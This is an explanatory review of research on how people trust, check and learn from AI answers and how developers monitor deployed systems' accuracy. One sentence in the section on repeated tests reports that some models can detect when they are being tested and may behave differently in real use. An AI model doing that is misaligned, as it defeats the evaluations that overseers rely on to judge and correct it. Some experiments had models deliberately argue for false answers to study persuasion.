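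Readers can find some errors from the explanation alone. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write the explanations, and three of the 12 for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% for other wrong explanations. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a chatbot could help readers by pointing out contradictions in its own answers, especially in long answers where readers might miss them.

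### Professionals and everyday work

Most participants in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. A professional might make better use of the same display. For example, a doctor who saw that one step of a diagnosis was doubtful could order a test to check it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI support in breast cancer care among the evidence that the effects of showing uncertainty depend on the user's background. Their results may therefore not apply to clinicians.

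Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited programmers with relevant skills, but gave them short exercises with a time limit. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues developed eight visual ways to mark uncertainty in summaries for intelligence analysts. They built four prototypes around an invented scenario. These prototypes can show how such a tool might look, but not whether analysts would make fewer mistakes with it.

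None of these experiments followed people using a display in their own jobs. Real work could make people more careful, because mistakes have consequences, or less careful, because they have many answers to get through. People at work would also see many answers from the same system and could learn from its mistakes which warnings to take seriously.

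## Experiments on repeated use: whether people learn when to trust

People who use the same AI system every day can see whether some of its earlier answers were right. If they learn from this, a badly calibrated confidence display might do little lasting harm, because users would start to discount it. Several research groups have tested whether people learn this way by having them use one system repeatedly.

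### Learning to correct a confidence figure

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a short task. In each round, participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

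| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted up or down | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently too confident or too cautious. They found it much harder to correct for one whose confidence was reversed, meaning it was higher when the AI was more likely to be wrong. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who used the reversed AI were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of people in the other groups.

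Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person's own estimate $v$ that it is right follows

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the difference between $v$ and the outcome. With the overconfident AI, the average values at the start imply that people believed any answer with a stated confidence above about 25%. By the end, this cut-off had risen to about 66%, not far from the best one of 75%.

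The correction resembles temperature scaling done in the user's head, so it cannot make the AI's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In this experiment the confidence already separated them almost perfectly, so someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Users of a chatbot with an AUROC of 0.7 would get much less consistent feedback on when to trust its confidence.

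### After a run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a system's confidence suddenly becomes misleading. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the outcome. The AI behaved consistently throughout for one group. For another, it gave wrong answers with 70–100% confidence on questions 11 to 15, then returned to normal.

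The group that saw the five confident errors bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the other group, and 78% of its bets were correct, compared with 89%. Bets fell less when the AI instead gave five right answers with low confidence, but earnings fell almost as much. After the misleading answers, people who had seen the confident errors earned about 4.0 cents per question and those who had seen the low-confidence right answers earned about 4.2, compared with 5.2 in the group that saw neither.

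Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. These results leave out the errors themselves:

| Confident errors seen | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
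| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

The effect of a single error on bets was not statistically significant. After five errors, people's decisions had almost recovered by the end, but their bets had not. Someone who is right 88% of the time earns about 4.1 cents per question by betting 5.4 cents, and would earn about 5.1 cents by betting 6.7. So people earned less mainly because they kept betting cautiously after they had largely relearned when the AI was right.

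Mistrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other.

This caution hurt participants' results only because the AI became reliable again, which they could not have foreseen. Li and Steyvers' participants had an easier task because their AI's bias never changed. Users of a real product may face a change like the one in the betting game whenever the developer replaces the model.

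*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that errors reduce reliance, although the experiment was not designed to test recovery. People bid to use an AI tool that generated diagrams. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

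### Advisers with good and bad records

Chatbots usually offer arguments instead of percentages. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record when it can argue for its answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, one at a time, and answered each again.

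In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. All three agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation depended on the experiment and group.

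The table shows how often the adviser won this final disagreement:

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown | Helpful so far | Mixed so far | Unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
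| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are not all comparable across experiments because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants were very unsure about the final question, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were confident about the final question, and the adviser was again right about half the time.

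Experiment 1 involved 123 students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The students relied significantly less on the unhelpful chatbot than on the helpful one, so they learned from its record. But most students who had just seen the unhelpful chatbot argue for four wrong answers in a row still followed it, even though such a record on two-choice questions is a reason to pick the opposite answer. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which shows that people can rely on a chatbot they don't trust much. Across all three groups, the final conversation raised students' average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

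Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who did not see the correct answers. The chatbot's record then made no difference to how often it won.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, which makes the comparison more reliable. When students saw the answers, the helpful chatbot talked 67% of them out of a correct belief and the unhelpful one 21%. When they did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

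The correct answers shifted people's reliance towards the chatbot with the good record, which made its one false claim more persuasive. They did not make people more resistant to false claims in general. Averaged over the two chatbots, people gave up their correct belief about as often with the answers (44%) as without them (43%). This matters for current chatbots because people who use a system that is usually right have good reason to trust it and get little practice at noticing its errors.

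A hint was one sentence that named an answer without giving reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but a good record made them more persuasive too, as long as people saw the correct answers. People may therefore be learning how often a source is right, rather than forming a relationship with a chatbot through conversation.

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people without the correct answers did not believe everything the chatbot said. It won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false claims did not rely on it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

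In Experiment 4, 263 US adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up choosing the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The paper's abstract reports these figures, which measure something different from the final disagreements in the table. The human advisers were not experts, and they had to argue for assigned answers, which differed from their own about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's.

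People sided with GPT-5 in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. In the final conversation, after it had built a helpful record, they did so in 90%, which was not a significant increase. So people trusted the model highly from the start, and their trust had more room to fall than to rise.

The main limitation is that the researchers told the models which answers to argue for and allowed them to lie, so the errors were deliberate persuasion and not ordinary mistakes. A chatbot that is simply mistaken might hedge, or correct itself when a user objects, whereas the models in these experiments abandoned a false claim in only 8% of conversations. Ordinary mistakes could also be harder to detect than some of these lies, because some of the assigned answers were difficult to defend. Participants also had only five short conversations in one session, and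 received no reward for accuracy.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to choose an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

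In the last two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| How the advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
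| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some "I don't know" responses. Putting money at stake made people decline to answer somewhat more often and follow the advice less, but the AI still had a large effect. With automatic advice and money at stake, the averages imply that people lost about 6.5 cents per question with AI and 0.7 cents without it.

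Press reports combined results from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* lists together a fall in "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%, and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from the second experiment. The confidence figures come from the third, in which only 17% of responses from people without AI were "I don't know" when no money was at stake. The accuracy figures combine several experiments.

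Answering instead of declining can be sensible if the adviser is usually right, and participants had no particular reason to expect this one to be so bad. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of those they checked failed on the hardest. They have not tested whether advice that is usually good reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent. Their results therefore show how people behave when an AI is much less reliable than they expect, but don't measure how much harm current chatbots do.

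### What users need in order to learn

Finding out whether their answers were right can help people judge an AI's individual answers, if they can also reason about them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. One group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, this group rejected its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%).

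This is an improvement in telling right advice from wrong, which a general loss of trust would not have produced. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the money. People who got both also did much better on a puzzle without AI (64.2% compared with 42.4%), so they were probably thinking harder. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

People may also adjust too little to what they learn about an adviser. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and in how reliable their stated confidence was. The participants took too little account of these differences.

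Everyday users rarely get feedback as good as these experiments provided. Programmers can run a chatbot's code and see within seconds whether it fails, but someone who follows advice about a diet or a career may wait years for a result, which will also depend on many other things. Jones and colleagues add that some questions, such as historical or political ones, may never have a decisive answer. Li and Steyvers, whose participants learned quickly, expect learning to be harder when people find out the correct answer late or never.

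Errors also become rarer as models improve, which leaves users with fewer to learn from. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user finds out the truth about one answer in ten. On average, the user will discover one error in every 200 answers. Li and Steyvers' participants saw about 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes.

The errors that users discover are also an unrepresentative sample. People most easily notice mistakes about subjects they already know, but they often consult a chatbot about subjects they don't. A patient who cannot tell a migraine from a haemorrhage cannot judge the chatbot's medical accuracy by reading its reply, and so has little basis for rating it. Asking more questions helps only if the patient finds out which answers were right from a doctor, a test or the course of the illness.

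## Surveys, interviews and usability tests: what users say they do and want

Warren and colleagues ran interviews and a survey before their experiment on labels and percentages, so readers can compare some of what users said about chatbots with how people reacted in the experiment.

### What "85% confident" means to users

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. The participants saw mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects, in which labels, percentages or wording indicated how confident the chatbot was. All eight thought this information was important, but they disagreed about what it meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview.

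Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing 20 claims and displays "85% confident". The interviewees' interpretations would lead to very different decisions:

| Reader's interpretation | What it implies about the 20 claims | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being correct | They are probably all correct | Check if an error would be costly |
| 85% of the answer is correct | Three are wrong | Look for the three errors |
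| 85% of the answer matches its source | 17 come from the source | Find out whether the source is reliable |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is little risk of error | Accept the answer |

Only the first interpretation matches what researchers mean by confidence. If an answer counts as correct only when all 20 claims are, and errors occur independently, an 85% chance that the whole answer is correct means each claim is about 99.2% likely to be right. Someone who expects three errors would therefore expect nearly 20 times the average number. A reader who thinks the system has checked the answer will accept such answers even though about one in seven contains an error.

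Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. For a question about their own health, one said, "I would want it to be 100%", a figure that a system could rarely report accurately. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should explain what the figure means and what it is based on, but their experiment did not test whether this helps.

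Interviewees also wanted sources, partly as evidence that the chatbot had done some research. But a link doesn't show that the chatbot used the page properly, just as high confidence doesn't show that it checked its answer. Several interviewees had found links to pages that didn't exist or wouldn't open. They preferred short quotations from the source, which would let them check a claim without reading a whole page.

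### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 14 said they always verified chatbot answers and 39 said they never did. The most common verification methods were looking for more information online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people online had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common.

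People may rarely ask for a confidence level because it doesn't occur to them, or because they doubt the reply would be reliable. But in the same survey, 79% of respondents rated it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-play.

Other surveys give very different figures for checking AI output. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed a national sample that included 1,163 US users. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked users which kinds of output they always verified. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, also published a survey, as did the company Clear Spark Digital in the press release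 *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026).

| Survey | Most checking reported | Least checking reported |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Always: 1% | Never: 4% |
| Clear Spark Digital | Consistently: 17% | – |
| F-Secure | Regularly: 30% | Rarely or never: 36% |
| Ryser and colleagues | Always: 38% | Never: 11% |
| Rainie and Anderson | Cross-check against other sources: 66% | – |
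| *Verification Without Distrust* | Always check factual content: 68% | Rarely: 9% |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Warren and colleagues asked about seven checking methods separately, including discussing the topic with friends, and had no overall question about how often people checked. Their "always" group may therefore contain only people who said they used every method every time. The 66% in Rainie and Anderson's survey may include people who cross-check only now and then. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Neither 66% figure alone is a good guide to how often people check.

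The surveys show more clearly when people check answers. A quarter of Ryser's participants said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One reported checking more when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical. The first two reasons fit the theory of when an answer is worth checking. Relying on the third is riskier, because a hallucination is by definition plausible. Several participants said they checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange, so they would miss many of the errors that are hardest to notice.

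### Reported and observed checking

Links to sources offer the closest comparison between what people say they do and what they actually do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, across six countries, about a third of people who saw AI-generated search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. A 2026 report summarised by Press Gazette found that 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through. In the experiment on sources by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never clicked a link.

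This suggests that people overstate how often they check, but doesn't prove it. The surveys and the experiment involved different people, and participants in the experiment had less reason to care about the answers than people looking up something for themselves. Researchers could test this better by asking people how often they check and then recording how often those same people do.

Some people contradict themselves within one survey. Ryser and colleagues found participants who said they always verified a chatbot's output but also accepted its summaries uncritically. They may not have thought that summaries needed checking. Surveys can also change the attitudes they measure. Ryser's questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and some participants who hadn't known about the problem said the example made them lose trust.

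Even an accurate report of how often people check would not show how many errors they find. Someone who checks one answer in five can truthfully say they check "sometimes" while accepting most errors unchecked. Skill also affects how many errors people catch. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they judged the information better.

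People may also overestimate their ability to judge a chatbot's accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could do this. Yet in the experiment, which recruited from the same online panel, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones.

Users' requests for a confidence display are similarly weak evidence that they would use it well. Some of Ryser's participants suggested a confidence score, 20% suggested that chatbots consistently cite sources, and 16% wanted clear warnings. Using these features takes more effort than asking for them, because users must attend to them and sometimes reject a convincing answer. When Villavicencio and colleagues displayed a percentage with each answer, people's decisions did not become more accurate.

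Interviewees' predictions about their own reactions may be unreliable too. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that they would "probably not use AI again" after a confident error. In the experiment, errors reduced trust only slightly more when the AI had expressed high confidence.

The surveys and interviews have other limits. Eight interviews can show that an interpretation exists but not how common it is, and all eight interviewees were under 30. The survey was much larger but excluded people who used AI less than once a month, who may be more sceptical. Four of the paper's six authors did the work at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots covered by the survey.

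### Faults in feedback tools

In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users said they had abandoned a chatbot because of poor or inaccurate answers. Most developers provide a form for reporting such answers, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* examines how well these forms work.

The researchers, from eBay and two research institutions in Berkeley, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features in 2025. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on those features. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Gemini, shopping assistants and six eBay features. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated the feedback tools of three products against 11 criteria, such as ease of navigation. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a clickable prototype of a new form.

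Feedback buttons were often hard to find. Some products hid them in a menu or showed them only when the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it. Even when thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were visible, some users took them for a simple vote and looked elsewhere when they wanted to report something serious. Others couldn't tell whether a thumb applied to the latest answer or to the whole feature.

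The forms also contained unclear terms, such as "overactive refusal", "text rendering" and "being lazy". Evaluators had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", so a developer who counts these reports may misjudge how often its system makes factual errors. In the prototype, users mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, although the researchers also meant it to cover harassment and bullying.

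Many feedback forms gave users little reason to fill them in. A message such as "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company. Most products also didn't explain who would see the feedback, what data would be sent with it or what would happen next. Some sent the vote before showing the user any privacy information.

### The recommended design

The researchers used these findings to recommend the following process:

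1. **Invite feedback.** Put high-contrast thumbs directly below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". All participants noticed thumbs in this position, while one complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Add a separate "Report a problem" option to the menu for serious issues.
2. **Open a short form.** Name the feature that the feedback is about, explain how the user will benefit, and let people send just a thumb if they don't want to add details.
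3. **Offer six to eight common reasons.** Let users choose more than one, and include harm and bias as well as "Other". Use different reasons for positive and negative feedback, and avoid technical terms.
4. **Provide a text box.** Make clear that users can explain the reasons they selected or raise something else. A label asking for "any other feedback" made some participants think the box was only for problems missing from the list.
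5. **Explain what happens to the data.** Put a brief privacy note beside the "Send" button, with a link to a page about feedback specifically.
6. **Confirm and thank.** Fill in the thumb, thank the user, link to further help if possible, and allow 5 to 10 seconds to withdraw the feedback. Then lock the thumbs so that nobody wonders whether a second click cancels the first.

The last step works better for immediate reactions than for errors people discover later. A patient might press thumbs-up for clear advice and learn the next day that the advice was wrong. By then the thumbs would be locked, so the patient would have to find the separate reporting option. The researchers suggest testing an "Edit" button, but it would also be temporary.

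Participants who chose "stereotyping or bias" also chose "offensive or inappropriate", so the researchers recommend combining them into a single option, "offensive or biased". This is easier for users, but a developer would then have to read the comments to find out whether complaints about bias were rising.

### Evidence for the design

A small usability test can find common problems. If a screen confuses a third of users, the chance that at least one of 13 participants will be confused is $1-(2/3)^{13}$, or more than 99%. For a problem that affects 5% of users, the chance is only about 49%. These figures assume that every participant sees the screen and resembles a typical user. In this study, each participant started with one of four eBay features, and all 13 were at least 36 years old.

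The test also didn't require participants to notice an error, which is the hardest part of reporting one. Researchers gave each participant an imaginary problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive response, and asked them to report it. The results can show whether people understood the form, but not whether they would recognise a false answer or take the trouble to report it. When asked about attaching screenshots, most participants thought the option could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't use it.

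eBay was closely involved in the study. It funded two of the four authors and employed the other two, and it edited the manuscript to remove confidential information. To reduce bias, only the researchers from outside the company planned, ran and analysed the user tests. The collaboration also has a practical advantage, because eBay plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype. It could then compare the new form with its existing ones to see whether customers report more problems and whether the reports are easier to act on.

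## Tracking accuracy after release: samples, drift tests and legal duties

A feedback form captures only the errors that users notice and report. To find out how often a system is wrong, its developer has to check a sample of answers that includes some that nobody complained about.

### The monitoring loop

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The system logs each question and answer, along with the model version and any documents the chatbot retrieved. Each month, pharmacists mark a random sample of the logged answers right or wrong without seeing how patients rated them. The hospital compares the share of right answers with a baseline, such as the first month's share, and investigates if it falls below a limit set in advance.

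The investigator first has to check whether the fall is real. New pharmacists may be marking more strictly, which the hospital can test by having them re-mark some old answers. If the fall is real, the log can show whether the errors are concentrated in one topic, language or model version. If they began with a new version, the hospital can go back to the previous one. But if the recommended dose of a drug has changed, the previous version would be wrong too, so the developer has to update the documents or retrain the model.

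Many organisations have not settled these steps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers by the US standards agency NIST. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline at all, and said it was unclear what to do once a monitor detected something odd. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, advises hospitals buying AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

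User reports can't replace the random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, and users report 2% of the wrong ones and 0.1% of the right ones. The developer receives 290 reports if accuracy is 90% and about 347 if it is 87%. That rise is noticeable, but reports would rise by about as much if accuracy stayed at 90% and users became a fifth more willing to report. Reports are better than a random sample for finding out what is going wrong, since at 90% accuracy about 70% of them concern real errors, compared with 10% of the sample.

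### How many answers someone has to check

Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose a developer checks $n$ answers in each of two periods and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ (80% power). The developer also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number needed in each period is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

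For a fall from 90% to 87%, this gives

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.09+0.1131)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}770.$$

The table assumes that an expert needs five minutes for each answer:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Answers to check per period | Expert time per period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 17 hours |
| 85% | 680 | 57 hours |
| 87% | 1,770 | 148 hours |
| 89% | 14,700 | 1,225 hours |

If the developer knows the baseline accurately from a very large earlier sample, about 840 answers are enough to detect the fall to 87%.

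Checking each topic separately can help more. A three-point fall in overall accuracy might come from a single topic that makes up a tenth of the questions and has dropped from 90% to 60%. About 30 answers on that topic per period would probably be enough to detect the drop. But the developer rarely knows in advance which topic to watch, and testing 20 topics at the 5% level will produce one false alarm per period on average.

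Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A developer who tests every week at the 5% level can expect two or three a year, about half of them for apparent improvements. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms, but the developer would have to check more answers or miss more real declines.

### A sepsis model that fell short of its developer's figures

A developer's baseline may not hold where the system is used. The best-known case is a conventional prediction model, not a chatbot, that the health records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

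Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because only 7% of stays involved sepsis. A model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time, compared with about 80% for Epic's model.

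Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The Michigan team also used different criteria for sepsis from Epic's, which may explain part of the gap.

The study did not show that the model had got worse, because it may never have worked well in Michigan. Getting worse would have been a sign of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can lower accuracy. Drift affected the same model a few months later. In April 2020, the hospital switched it off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021). Another 2021 study, by Wong, Cao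 and colleagues, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day across 24 US hospitals rose from 9% to 21% around the first COVID-19 admissions. Anyone could have seen that rise without knowing which patients had sepsis, but they couldn't have told from the count alone how many of the extra alerts were false.

Epic has since rebuilt the model. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't describe the current version. Local training also makes the model differ between hospitals, so each hospital needs its own baseline.

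### Changed inputs and repeated tests

A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but the labels that show whether a system's outputs were correct are often late, costly or unavailable after release, according to Dolin and colleagues (quoted by Rao and colleagues). Developers then have to look for indirect signs that accuracy has fallen.

One sign is a change in what users ask. A developer can compare the lengths, languages and topics of this month's messages with last month's. It can also train a small model to distinguish old messages from new ones. If that model does better than chance on messages it wasn't trained on, the messages have changed.

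Such tests are hard to act on because they are very sensitive. Suppose a chatbot is right on 81% of medical questions and 91% of the rest, and the medical share rises from 10% to 13% from one month to the next. With 5,000 messages from each month, that rise is far too large to be chance, yet overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.7%. Tests on the questions can also miss a real loss of accuracy. If new research overturns the advice on a common drug, patients may ask the same questions as before and get answers that are now wrong.

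Developers can also run the same set of test questions every day to detect changes in the system itself, such as a faulty update. This takes far fewer questions than comparing two separate samples, because each answer is compared with the earlier answer to the same question. If an update changes 4% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by three percentage points. About 430 questions would be enough to detect that drop with the same power as before.

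However, a fixed set of questions covers only the problems somebody thought to include, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic released faults that their routine tests had missed. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. Answers also vary between attempts, so the developer has to run the test several times on one version to learn how much variation is normal.

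A badly chosen test set can also mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had only switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would get the same result. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added an equal number of non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. That is still a large drop, but it puts the newer version at the level of guessing rather than far below it.

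### Automated graders

A second language model can mark thousands of live answers for little money. It will make mistakes, and these shrink the decline that the developer sees. Suppose the grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the chatbot's true accuracy is $a$, the share of answers that pass is

$$q=0.95a+0.30(1-a).$$

When accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the pass rate falls from 88.5% to about 86.6%. The developer can calculate the true accuracy $a$ from the pass rate $q$ using $a=(q-0.30)/0.65$, but needs about 4,500 marked answers per period instead of 1,770. Marking that many is usually practical with an automated grader.

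A change in the grader's own accuracy is more serious. Suppose users start asking about a new treatment on which neither model is reliable, and the grader now passes 50% of wrong answers. If the chatbot's accuracy is 87%, the pass rate would be 89.2%, which is higher than before the chatbot's accuracy declined, so the dashboard would show an improvement. To catch this, experts have to keep marking some of the answers the grader marks, including answers on new topics, so that the developer can estimate the grader's error rates again.

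One response is to use several graders. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contract to develop a panel of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports across 1 million exams. A panel can outvote a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that most of them share, which is a real possibility when the models have learned from much the same text.

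### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Developers can also estimate accuracy from the system's confidence in each answer. The simplest method is to take the average, which equals the system's accuracy if the system is well calibrated on current questions.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Using a set of answers that experts have checked, the developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are right. The estimated accuracy on new answers is the share above that threshold.

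In this example, experts have checked 100 answers and the developer wants to estimate accuracy on 100 new ones:

| Confidence | Checked answers | Of these, correct | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 65% | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| 45% | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The system's average confidence in the new answers is 74%. That is probably too high as an estimate of accuracy, because the system's confidence in the checked answers averaged 81% and only 70% of them were right. For ATC, 70 of the checked answers are above a threshold of 75%. Of the new answers, 50 are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

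A third estimate applies the accuracy observed at each level to the new answers:

$$0.9\times30+0.8\times20+0.4\times30+0.2\times20=59.$$

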